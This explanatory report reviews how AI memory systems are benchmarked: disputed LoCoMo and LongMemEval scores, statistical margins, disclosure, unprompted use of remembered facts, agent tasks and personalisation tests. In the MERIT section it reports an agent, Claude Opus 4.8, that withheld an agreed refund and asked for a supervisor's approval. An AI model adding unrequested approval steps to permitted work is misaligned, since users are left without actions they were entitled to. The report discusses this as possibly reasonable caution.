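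Zep first claimed that its system scored 84% on LoCoMo. According to Atlan's summary of the exchange, Mem0 replied that the correct figure was 58.44% because Zep had wrongly included the benchmark's adversarial questions. Zep then acknowledged a calculation error and corrected its score to 75.14%.

Mem0's figures imply that the 84% score counted correct answers to adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total. On the usual 1,540 questions, 84% is about 1,294 correct answers and 58.44% is 900. Adding about 394 correct adversarial answers but still dividing by 1,540 would give 84%. Counting all 446 adversarial questions in the total would raise 58.44% only to 68%, even if every one were answered correctly. However, Zep's own correction was much smaller and left the two companies' scores for the same product almost 17 points apart.

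A later comparison by EverMemOS, another developer, put Zep well ahead of Mem0, at 85.22% to 64.20%. Zep now claims 94.7%.

| Who produced the figure | Zep's LoCoMo score |
|---|---|
| Mem0, in its 2025 paper | 65.99% |
| Zep, original claim | 84% |
| Mem0, correcting that claim | 58.44% |
| Zep, after its own correction | 75.14% |
| EverMemOS, with GPT-4.1 mini as the reader | 85.22% |
| Zep, with GPT-5.4 as reader and judge | 94.7% |

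Zep's allegations about the set-up are plausible. Letta, which develops MemGPT, similarly complains in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that it couldn't work out how Mem0 had run MemGPT on LoCoMo, and that Mem0 didn't answer its questions. *ATANT v1.1* also cites two users who publicly reported that they couldn't reproduce Mem0's scores. None of this establishes what Zep would have scored in a properly run comparison in 2025.

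Simpler methods did about as well as Mem0 and Zep. GPT-4o mini scored 72.9% when given the whole conversation, compared with 68.5% for Mem0's best version and about two points more for Zep after correction. Letta scored 74.0% by putting the conversations in a file and letting an agent using GPT-4o mini search it.

### An audit of one LongMemEval-S result

Chanhnourack's September 2026 audit, revised in October, shows how much the score of one system, the author's own product Archivist, can vary. Its best configuration answered 479 of the 500 questions correctly on one pass and 475 on the next. When the same judge marked the first pass's answers again, three verdicts changed and the total became 478.

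Chanhnourack also gave the same retrieved material to different readers:

| Reader | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 479 and 475 |
| Grok 4.6 | 476 and 474 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 93 |

The readers also differed in their tools and background instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Nemotron's very low score might be due to a technical fault. The four strongest readers scored within 14 questions of each other, and their order can depend on the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol, which Chanhnourack tested later, answered five fewer questions correctly than Opus when GPT-4o was the judge (474 to 479), but two more when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge (471 to 469). Sonnet accepted 20 of Opus's 30 abstention answers, while GPT-4o accepted 27.

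Chanhnourack tried to improve a system's draft answers with a verifier that could revise them. The verifier corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers but made 11 of 58 right ones wrong. At those rates, a system with 475 right answers would lose about 90 of them and gain at most 6. The verifier would have looked useful if Chanhnourack had tested it only on wrong answers.

Even a test on previously correct answers can miss damage if it includes too few of them. A different Grok configuration broke none of 60 such answers, but it scored 461 and 465 on the full set of 500 questions, well below the original. Chanhnourack estimates that it broke about 3.4% of correct answers. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage in 60 answers was $0.966^{60}$, or about 13%. A test would need 87 answers to bring that chance below 5%.

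Chanhnourack used all 500 of these questions in development. Repeated runs can show random variation, but not how far the design has adapted to the questions.

### What is left to distinguish at the top

These are some of the highest published LongMemEval scores in late 2026. Several developers give only percentages, converted here to questions.

| System | Correct out of 500 | Reader | Main caveat |
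|---|---|---|---|
| ContextStream | 484 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tuned on half of the questions |
| agentmemory | 481 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence-only data |
| Archivist | 479 and 475 | Claude Opus 5 | Developed on all the questions |
| Chronos | 478 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single figure, no answer-by-answer results |
| Agent Zero Memory | 478 | Not given here | Data version and judge not named |
| Mem0 | 472 | Not stated | Judge not stated |
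| supermemory | 470 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Different reader |
| Mastra | 468 | GPT-5 mini | Usually quoted as a category average |

ContextStream has the strongest claim to first place because it set aside half of the questions and recorded its target before testing on them. It answered 239 of those 249 questions correctly, or 96.0%. Its plan required 240 correct answers to claim a lead, so it describes itself as level with the leaders.

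Further gains on this test may have to come mostly from the reader. For 491 of the 500 questions, ContextStream's reader received every session that contained evidence. ContextStream did worst on multi-session questions. It missed ten of them, and in seven of those the reader had all the evidence but still answered wrongly.

Giving the model the full history can work as well as a memory system on LongMemEval-S. With the same local model as the reader, Yadav's system scored 463 and the full history scored 464, but the full history used about 4.7 times as much text. Cost therefore separates good systems better than accuracy does. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, tested their system with eight models. Accuracy varied by 3.4 points, while the cost per question varied about 30-fold. Accuracy can still improve on longer histories. Yadav's system answered only 427 of 500 questions correctly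 on the version with about 1.5 million tokens per history.

On LoCoMo, ContextStream reports 1,474 right answers out of 1,540, but 65 of them are to the 99 questions with faulty reference answers.

### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask. If a system gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

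LoCoMo has 96 questions that also need general knowledge. If a system scores 70% on them, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so its true accuracy could easily be 62% or 78%. For a score of 95% on 500 questions, the margin is about 2 points.

Evaluators often use the Wilson interval for scores near 100%. The interval is lopsided and never goes above 100%. It runs from 94.9% to 98.0% for ContextStream's score of 484 and from 92.7% to 96.6% for Archivist's score of 475.

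Repeated runs reduce only part of this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the score on question $i$ as $x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the system's average score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is random variation. Averaging $R$ runs gives a variance of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)/R}{n}.$$

Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Zep reports its corrected LoCoMo score as 75.14% ± 0.17, where the ± 0.17 presumably reflects variation between runs. The margin from having only 1,540 questions is about 2.2 points, even if every question is independent.

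### Ten conversations are a small sample

LoCoMo's questions aren't independent, because they come from only ten conversations. If a system misunderstands who someone's sister is, it may get several questions about that conversation wrong. With $m$ questions per conversation and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a conversation, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}540}{1+153 \times 0.02} \approx 380.$$

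A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it doubles the margin of error. Zep's becomes about 4.4 points.

The value of 0.02 is a reasonable assumption. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), one system's accuracy varied by 17 points across the ten LoCoMo conversations. If its overall accuracy was between 70% and 80%, that spread suggests a correlation of roughly 0.01, but ten conversations are too few to estimate it well.

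Clustering can widen an interval much more than this. *DMV-Bench* (2026), a test of visual memory, reports a 95% interval of 35.2% to 36.4% for one score when the questions are treated as independent. Accounting for related questions widens the interval to 31.3%–39.4%.

*MemSIF* (2026) calculates such an interval with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws ten LoCoMo conversations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all the questions in those conversations. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only ten conversations, even this interval is rough. LongMemEval avoids most of the problem because each question has its own history.

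### Comparing answers to the same questions

Two systems that take the same test find many of the same questions easy or hard. Comparing their results question by question removes this shared variation. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only system A gets right and $c$ the number that only system B gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

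Chanhnourack gave GPT-6.1 Sol either Archivist's full material or only the sessions from a simpler search. The model answered 474 questions correctly with the full material and 454 with the simpler search, and the separate 95% intervals for these scores overlap slightly. But it answered 23 questions correctly only with the full material, and three only with the simpler search. The paired difference is 4.0 percentage points, with a margin of 2.0. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 3 would occur less than once in 10,000 times, according to the exact form of McNemar's test.

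Archivist's Opus and Grok readers disagreed on 23 questions in the first pass, 13 in favour of Opus and 10 in favour of Grok. That split could easily occur by chance. With 23 disagreements, passing the usual 5% threshold would take a split of at least 17 to 6, a lead of 11 questions. If other leading systems disagree about as often, ContextStream's lead of six questions over Chronos is too small to show that ContextStream is better. Testing this would require both systems' results for every question.

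A paired comparison on LoCoMo still has to account for the questions being grouped within ten conversations. *MINDSET* (2026) does this and finds an average token F1 gain of 2.6 points over the memory system LightMem. The interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 6.4, so the gain could be due to chance.

Leaderboards also raise the risk of false positives, because readers compare many systems at once. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test. After correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

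### A matched comparison and what to disclose

ContextStream doesn't run competitors' products, because it might set them up badly and publish scores that are too low. That avoids Zep's complaint against Mem0, but the resulting table compares scores obtained with different reader and judge models. A better solution is to use the same models for every system and ask each developer to check the configuration before the test begins.

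*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) shows how to compare memory methods using the same models. GPT-6 Luna writes the memories and answers the questions for every method, and GPT-4o mini judges all the answers. Each method keeps its own way of organising and searching its records.

The results of a matched comparison apply only to the models used in it. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Mem0 scored 56.6% on LongMemEval with one small model and 59.4% with another, compared with the 94.4% that Mem0's developers report. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with the reader model that the product will use.

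Penfield Labs asks developers to disclose at least how the system processes the history, the embedding model (which turns text into numbers for searching by meaning), the answer prompt, the judge and its prompt, the number of runs and the standard deviation. The cases above call for several additions. An adequate disclosure might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
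| Data | LongMemEval-S, version cleaned in September 2025, all 500 questions |
| Score | 468, 471 and 466 correct in three complete runs; 26, 27 and 25 of the 30 abstention questions |
| Models and prompts | Exact versions and full prompts for writing, searching, answering and judging |
| Reader's tools | None |
| Use in development | 250 questions used for tuning; average of 233 correct on the other 250 |
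| Other systems | Same reader and judge; each developer approved the settings |
| Tokens | 6,200 per question for the reader; 310,000 per history to write the memories |
| Delay | Median of 1.8 seconds from question to answer |
| Published files | Every answer and verdict, with question numbers |

The entry on tools matters because a reader with web access may find the answers online. In one of Chanhnourack's runs with tools enabled, a search returned a public discussion that quoted the expected answer.

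Token counts should include the tokens used to write memories as well as those used to read them. supermemory lists 5,012 tokens per question beside its self-reported score of 94.0%, which is useful, but a system can keep that number low by using many tokens before the question is asked. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to process a single LoCoMo conversation. They call the measurement independent, although it comes from Mem0's paper.

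A provider may update a model without changing its name, so several runs of one system on the same day can miss changes over time. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, accuracy on one category comparison shifted by 4 points between runs a week apart. Competing systems should therefore run over the same period, preferably in alternating batches, and the report should give the dates.

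## Whether a remembered fact is used when nobody asks for it

Developers mostly compare scores from direct questions such as "What food am I allergic to?", which test recall on request. Maya's dinner request tests whether the assistant recognizes, without a reminder, that the allergy matters and leaves peanuts out.

### A four-month trial

*MemUse* tested whether better recall makes users more satisfied. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with Luke, a companion built on GPT-4.1 mini. They held 1,872 sessions and rated them from 1 to 7.

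Each session used one of seven memory conditions, chosen at random. In the simplest, Luke received only a short summary of earlier conversations. Three conditions added earlier turns to that summary: the most important 10%, the most important 50%, or all of them. The other three added ten turns found by searching one of those same three sets.

The researchers also tested the seven conditions on three existing sets of direct questions, including LoCoMo. Average accuracy ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with all the earlier turns. But no condition's average satisfaction rating differed from that of the summary alone by more than about 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings. The satisfaction analysis left out 11 users, nine of them because they gave nearly the same rating every time, but including everyone gave the same result. Sessions with all the earlier turns used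 22 times as many input tokens as those with only the summary.

### Seventy-two real moments

Memory might matter a great deal in a few sessions and not at all in the rest, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 search the transcripts for moments when someone explicitly drew on an earlier conversation. People confirmed 147 of the 154 moments it found. Luke raised an earlier topic in 66 of them, and the user referred back to something in 62, with phrases like "As I mentioned before". In another 11, the user tested Luke with a question like "Do you remember?", and in the remaining eight, the user reacted to being remembered.

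The *MemUse* test set contains 72 of the 73 moments that users initiated. In one, a user plans to relax with the music Luke recommended the other day. Luke had suggested Bruno Mars and several Japanese artists. With the full history in its prompt, the model wished the user a peaceful moment and named nobody. The researchers score each moment in three ways:

| Score | What it measures | Result in this example |
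|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Whether the model can state the facts when asked, such as which upbeat artist Luke recommended | It names Bruno Mars |
| Natural integration | Whether the ordinary reply shows memory of the topic | No |
| Reference | How many of the facts behind the direct questions appear in the ordinary reply | None of four |

There are 316 direct questions in all, or 4.4 per moment. The three scores can differ widely for the same system:

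| Model and memory | Direct questions | Natural integration | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, summary only | 44.9% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, full history | 78.8% | 22.2% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 72.3% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5, full history | 82.9% | 52.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with Letta | 61.4% | 56.9% | 10.8% |

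Adding the full history greatly improved GPT-4.1 mini's answers to direct questions but did not improve its ordinary replies. GPT-5.5 used memories unprompted more often, but it did about as well with only the summary (53.4%) as with the full history. Mem0 had the lowest score on direct questions and the highest on unprompted use of memories. A short list of relevant records may make relevant facts easier for the model to identify, although searching the raw turns didn't have this effect.

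In another experiment, the model first listed relevant details from the full history and then wrote its reply with that list in the prompt. The list contained the right details in 48 cases. The reply left them out in 37 of those cases, where better search would not have helped.

The researchers then compared these scores with the users' ratings in 48 sessions. Accuracy on direct questions was almost uncorrelated with satisfaction (0.03), while natural integration had a correlation of 0.29. Sessions in which Luke picked up the user's reference scored 0.56 standard deviations higher.

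Luke's unprompted reminders didn't raise satisfaction, even when they were accurate and well timed. In one badly timed case, a user said good night and Luke started praising how they were coping with their son's illness. The eight badly timed reminders that were rated averaged 0.48 standard deviations below the user's usual rating, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from −1.17 to +0.21. Timing belongs in a test of reminders, and *MemoProAgent* (2026) grades it together with content in a setting where the assistant must decide whether to speak at all.

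### How far the trial supports the conclusion

Every condition included a summary, so the flat ratings show only that adding more memory to a summary made no detectable difference, not that users are indifferent to memory. But the summaries were usually vague. The summary contained at least half of the important words in the relevant facts for only one of the 72 moments.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a benefit that appears only at these moments. They occurred in 48 of the 1,270 sessions in the main analysis, or 3.8%. Suppose that successful use really does raise a session's rating by 0.56 standard deviations. Going from no successes to success every time would then raise the overall average by only

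$$0.038 \times 0.56 \approx 0.02$$

standard deviations. The trial had an 84.5% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25, but only a 20.9% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Users also switched between conditions from session to session, so the trial couldn't show how they would feel after months with a consistently better memory.

The evidence linking natural integration to satisfaction is weaker still. The 48 sessions came from 16 users, and Luke succeeded in only 11 sessions. Counting one ambiguous session as a failure reduces the correlation from 0.29 to 0.25 and raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.088. The researchers also didn't randomise whether Luke used a memory, so users may have enjoyed some conversations more for other reasons that also made it easier for Luke to pick up a reference. The finding is plausible and deserves a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that natural use causes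 satisfaction.

The contrast between 78.8% and 7.9% should also be read cautiously, because no sensible reply would include every fact, and Luke's instructions called for one or two sentences. If each reply had mentioned exactly one relevant fact, the reference score would have been 72/316, or about 23%. That is a more realistic standard, though 7.9% is still well below it.

A fact can also shape a reply without appearing in it. If Maya asks for dinner ideas and the assistant suggests grilled fish because of her allergy, a count of recited facts misses this. The natural integration score doesn't require a reply to contain particular facts, but its judge can score a reply higher just for seeming to remember. A prompt telling GPT-4.1 mini to mention remembered details raised its score by 16 points, even when only the summary was available. The *MemUse* researchers suspect that the judge was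 partly responding to phrases such as "As you mentioned". On a sample of 56 replies, the judge's agreement with two human markers was modest, with kappas of 0.43 and 0.21.

### Requests with no reminder in them

The user referred to the past in all 72 moments, but Maya's dinner request does not. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests cases much closer to hers. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons normally contain almond flour, but neither the allergy record nor the request mentions almonds.

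They inserted each of 125 such facts into a long history, continued for another 38 sessions, and then asked a direct question and made an indirect request like the one for macarons. Six memory systems, each tested with two embedding models, answered 76% to 100% of the direct questions correctly but applied the fact in only 3.2% to 14.4% of the indirect requests. The same reader, GPT-5-mini, applied the fact 84.0% of the time when it was included directly in the prompt.

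The main fault here was in the search, which got the necessary fact to the reader at most 12% of the time on indirect requests. But in the diary trial, the model often failed to use facts that were already in its prompt. A developer who sees only that the assistant ignored an allergy can't tell which problem to fix, so the evaluator should save the exact text that reached the reader.

Keeping important facts in every prompt helped a great deal. When Li, Du and colleagues had a model maintain a profile of up to 200 lines and gave the whole profile to the answering model each time, that model applied 68.8% of the facts. But a profile can still omit the fact that matters. MemoryOS, which also keeps a user profile in the prompt, never applied more than 14.4% of the facts.

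These low scores don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate items because the fact and the request were too similar, which left mainly the cases hardest for search. Some passes also had nothing to do with memory. In one configuration, the system HippoRAG 2 passed 8.8% of the requests even though the fact reached the reader in only 0.8%, perhaps because the reader gave a general warning. The test doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an assistant that warned everyone about every allergen could do well.

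*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers goals, values and emotional states as well as plain facts. For example, a user says they want to avoid distractions before an exam, and later asks whether to start a new TV series. A model generated pairs of remarks like these, and the researchers removed pairs whose two remarks were similar in wording or meaning. People then checked that a reply to the later remark should draw on the earlier one, and the researchers inserted the pairs into LoCoMo's conversations. A judge decides whether the reply takes the earlier remark into account, rather than comparing the reply with one reference answer.

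Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on the original LoCoMo questions and 26.1% on the new ones. Mem0, with GPT-4o as the reader, scored 57.2% and 15.8%.

Part of this drop probably comes from what the test counts as a good reply. In one example, a user gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis, then remarks months later that they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. The judge rejects a generic reply, but many attentive friends would respond warmly without mentioning the cousin. It is easier to tell whether a memory affects behaviour when a request has a clearly wrong answer, such as satay for Maya.

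### When the assistant has to act

An assistant that can use software tools can do more damage with a forgotten or outdated fact, because it may send money or change a booking. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests such assistants with a set of tasks called MERIT. In a typical customer-service task, the user and the assistant agree on a refund in one session, but the user says not to issue it yet. In a later session, they change the amount. In the final session, the user asks for the refund without stating the amount, and a program checks whether the assistant refunds the right amount.

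MERIT's leak check confirms that the required value appears neither in the final session's inputs nor in the starting database. It worked well in the main pilot, where agents with no memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. Mishra and Mishra also found a less obvious leak. In early runs, some agents issued the refund too early, during the first session, so the final check passed even if the agent then did nothing. They now count a success only if the correct change happens during the final session.

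In one set of runs, GPT-4.1 mini searched its records by meaning. The agent received the latest value in 55 final sessions but acted on it in only 30 (55%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 67%. It is probably a little higher than measured, because the checking program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. A person who labelled 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, all for this reason.

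The agent may also have been confused rather than inattentive, since a search can return the old and new values together with nothing to show which is current. Memories that replace old values did much better. These are the success rates on personal-assistant tasks with updated facts:

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 30% | 60% | 37% |
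| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Full transcripts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent can also remember a fact and have good reason not to act on it. Given full transcripts in the customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time. It quoted the agreed refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the earlier chat. A real company might prefer this caution. Running each model with the full history shows how much of its failure comes from such caution rather than faulty memory.

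Mishra and Mishra also calculate what each additional success costs:

$$\text{extra successes per dollar} = \frac{\text{success rate with memory} - \text{success rate without}}{\text{cost per session with memory} - \text{cost per session without}}.$$

On the easiest customer-service tasks, the fact store raised success from 0% to 100% and added about \$0.0002 per session, which works out to 4,839 extra successes per dollar. Full transcripts gave 1,222 to 1,741, depending on the type of task. These costs include the model calls that write the memories. All the methods cost well under a cent per session, so reliability matters more than price here. But MERIT's histories have only four to six sessions, and resending all forty of Maya's sessions would cost much more.

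He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, set 701 longer tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent might buy a soundbar in one session and have to choose a compatible wall mount in the next. On average across task types, no system in the main comparison completed more than 20% of the tasks, and none completed a single group-travel task. The researchers contrast these results with near-perfect scores on tests such as LoCoMo.

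Forgetting alone doesn't explain most of these failures. When He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps, along with short notes on how to do the work, success rose by only 1.6 percentage points on shopping and 5 points on travel. The agents still had to combine many constraints, which they often couldn't do. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a small model earned between 2.6% and 4.0% partial credit on the travel tasks with every memory method, so the tasks couldn't distinguish between the methods. An evidence-only run beforehand would show whether an agent can do a task at all.

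### Building a test from an assistant's own logs

A developer can learn what its users ask for from its own logs, but it needs their consent before turning private conversations into test items. Participants in *MemUse* agreed in advance to public release and had a month to withdraw, and one did. The researchers then removed identifying details from the text. A developer should ask specifically for permission to use conversations in testing, limit who can read them, and delete the items of any user who withdraws. It should also remove or replace details about other people, such as Maya's brother, who never agreed to take part.

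A model can search the logs for phrases like "as I mentioned", and people can check the results. The diary users produced about one such moment every 26 sessions, so collecting 200 would take roughly 5,200 sessions. This search will miss requests like Maya's, which contain no reference to the past. The evaluator can find those by starting with facts that have practical consequences, such as allergies, budgets and deadlines, and looking through the user's later sessions for requests that those facts should affect. Two people should judge independently whether each fact changes the right response. Reading a random sample of complete sessions helps estimate how many cases the search missed.

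For each item, the evaluator keeps only the history up to the request. The request and the rest of the current session must not repeat the fact being tested. The marking rule should describe the required behaviour. For a user with a peanut allergy, "suggests no dish that normally contains peanuts" is a better rule than "mentions the allergy", because a response can then earn credit for suggesting a suitable dish without explaining the choice.

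The evaluator then runs the request on the original history and on a copy with every mention of the fact removed, rebuilding the memory from scratch each time. The direct question needs its own run, since asking it first would put the allergy into the current conversation. Suppose that 100 dinner requests, many for dishes that often contain peanuts, give these invented results:

| Run | Correct when asked about the allergy | Safe dinner suggestions |
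|---|---|---|
| Memory system, original history | 96% | 71% |
| Memory system, allergy removed | 0% | 38% |
| Reader with only the evidence | 100% | 95% |

With the memory, 71% of the system's suggestions were safe for someone with Maya's allergy, but 38% would have been safe without it. The memory therefore added 33 percentage points out of a possible 57, or 58% of the gain this reader could achieve. This comparison detects a fact's influence even if the assistant never mentions the fact. The evaluator should also report that 29% of the suggestions were still unsafe, because that matters more to Maya.

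The set also needs requests where the fact is irrelevant, to catch an assistant that mentions the allergy in every conversation. The evaluator can test the judge with a reply that says "Since you're allergic to peanuts" and then recommends satay with peanut sauce. If the judge accepts that reply, the marking rule needs revision.

The developer would have to run a live trial to find out whether unprompted use of remembered facts makes people more satisfied. Assigning each user to one version for several weeks, rather than switching versions every session, would give the effects of a better memory time to build up. Both versions should use safety information such as allergies, and the trial can vary the use of facts that matter less for safety, such as a preference for short recipes.

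## Whether the response suits the person

Personalisation quality is how well a response suits a particular user, and it requires more than recall. Maya's assistant might pass the dinner test by suggesting a meal without peanuts, but still give her a three-hour recipe when she now gets home at nine, write 900 words when she sends one-line messages, or open with a remark about her weight. To suit the user, an assistant has to choose the facts that are relevant to the request, infer preferences the user never stated, adapt its manner as well as its content, and leave out facts that don't belong.

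Perplexity would reveal little about any of this. If a model has learned that Maya likes quick recipes, it may predict her next message slightly better, but that measures how well it predicts her and not how well it answers her. Probing questions and retrieval scores miss most of these failures too:

| Failure | Would probing questions detect it? | Would retrieval scores detect it? |
|---|---|---|
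| The assistant plans dinner around her old interest in marathons and ignores her late hours | No, because it may state both facts correctly when asked | Only if the evaluator has marked her late hours as evidence |
| It never works out that she now prefers quick recipes | Only if the evaluator has worked this out and asks about it | Rarely, because the clues may be spread over many sessions |
| It answers a one-line message with an essay | No | No |
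| It mentions her weight in a letter to her landlord | No | No, because Recall@k has no penalty for extra records |

### Tests of following a preference

Among the standard recall tests, LongMemEval comes closest to measuring whether a response suits the person, through its 30 preference questions. The judge marks each reply against a rubric that describes what would suit the tastes the user mentioned in one earlier session. Each question counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two systems is a difference of only three answers.

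PrefEval, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), is harder to pass by luck because its requests are written so that a generic answer conflicts with the user's preference. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a standard list of attractions would include jazz clubs. Users state some preferences openly and only imply others. The set has about 3,000 preferences on 20 topics, but no preference changes during the conversation.

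Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, introduced PersonaMem, which does include change. It has 20 invented people, more than 180 histories of up to 60 sessions, and about 6,000 questions of seven types. The model sees four possible replies and picks the one that best fits the user's current situation. The other three rely on outdated or irrelevant information. These are the average scores of 15 models on six of the types, where guessing would give 25%:

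| What the reply has to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Follow the whole course of a preference | 62% |
| Draw on a fact the user shared | 46% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits current preferences | 43% |
| Apply what it knows to a new kind of situation | 36% |

The models did best when the reply was about the user's past and worst when they had to apply that past to something new. All 15 date from 2025 or earlier, so this pattern is more informative than their scores. Researchers still use PersonaMem. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, from September 2026, tests on both PersonaMem and PrefEval. *Beyond Memory Construction* reports that its system beat the best competitor on PersonaMem by a relative 4.5% with one reader model and 7.3% with another.

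Choosing among four replies is easier to mark than writing one, but it tests a different skill. Jiang and colleagues also offer a version that does not show the model the options together. The evaluator calculates the average log-probability per token that the model gives each reply, and counts the reply with the highest average as the model's choice. This is the same as choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity, and is probably the best use of perplexity for this purpose. Someone still has to write a suitable reply in advance.

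Some of the replies that PersonaMem counts as best are debatable. In one example, a user who likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule later says they have had no time to cook. The expected reply suggests weekly bento deliveries, "since you seem to love routine". In another, a user who now prefers Mediterranean food mentions a visit to an Italian restaurant, and the expected reply points out the inconsistency. A real person might find both replies presumptuous. Three annotators checked 90 of the question-and-reply pairs, and 90% passed as the best response, but the annotators were not the users in the conversations.

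### Preferences that nobody stated

Most people reveal their preferences to an assistant indirectly, for example by asking it to polish an email that mentions a vegetarian lunch. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from such clues, with 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences, most of them implied. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without the user's history or that failed their other checks, which left about 30%.

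The OpenAI models tested got 37% to 48% right. Removing unrelated conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, did not noticeably help, so the difficulty was in interpreting the clues rather than finding them, and better search would do little. Training helped more. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on similar questions to keep a 2,000-token profile of each user, reached 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on replies it wrote itself, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat marked. GPT-5-Chat scored about 46% on both.

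Accuracy also depended on how typical the user's preference was. Across the tested models, it averaged 48.9% when the preference matched a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. A system can therefore get some answers right by treating Maya as a typical woman of her age and job. Evaluators should report accuracy on atypical preferences separately to test whether the system has learned Maya's own preferences. The models also confused the user with other people. When a preference belonged to someone else, such as the sender of a message the user wanted translated, accuracy averaged 17.5%, although this varied widely.

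### The roles that memories play in a reply

Recall@k divides records into evidence and everything else. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, use a finer division. Suppose Maya asks, "What should I cook for my manager on Friday?" Their scheme would sort her records roughly like this:

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Contains the information she wants | "Rui said he loves mushroom risotto" |
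| Clarifying | Settles whom or what the question is about | "My new manager is called Rui" |
| Enriching | Makes the reply more useful | "My flat has only two hobs" |
| Distracting | Looks relevant but misleads | "My old manager in Leeds was vegan" |
| Irrelevant | Has no bearing on the question | "My train was late" |

One study gave three models between 0 and 100 retrieved records and had an LLM judge score the replies on several qualities, including constraint awareness, which is whether a reply respects limits the user has stated or implied. Clarifying records improved both accuracy and constraint awareness, while irrelevant records made replies drift off topic and overlook constraints. As the number of records grew, constraint awareness rose and then fell. Sometimes it fell while accuracy stayed about the same, and a test that scored only accuracy would have missed the decline in those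 cases.

The models also made more mistakes about the world when they received records than when they received none, apparently because personal context led them to make more claims. The main limitation of this user-centred framework is that a language model reading the user's history stands in for the user. It can check whether a reply respects a stated budget, but not whether the person would have liked the reply.

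### The argument of *Beyond Recall*

Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, makes a more basic objection to recall tests. Every target in LongMemEval is something that someone literally said in the history, so a system could get a perfect score without being able to predict how the user would reason about a new situation. Two people can share the same facts, such as a job offer abroad and an ageing parent, and reach opposite decisions.

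"Literally said" is a little too strong, because the system has to count Maya's cookbooks itself and a preference question calls for a new suggestion. But Gulaya is right on the central point, since all the evidence is stated and none of the questions is about what the user would decide.

To measure the missing ability, Gulaya split 14 public-domain autobiographies in half. From each first half, software produced a "Behavioral Specification", a document of about 7,000 tokens that describes how the author tends to judge and react, with patterns such as "spiritual integrity over social cost". A model then predicted how the author would respond to situations in the second half, and five LLM judges scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the author actually wrote. In other runs, the model received no context, the whole first half, a list of extracted facts, or records from Mem0, Letta,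 Zep or Supermemory.

The specification improved predictions overall and provided most of the benefit of the full text with about a twenty-fifth of the tokens. It helped most with authors the model had learned little about in training, which is encouraging because models know nothing about most users. But it sometimes made answers worse when the question required plain recall. This supports Gulaya's claim that recall and interpretation are different abilities, and is a good reason to score them separately.

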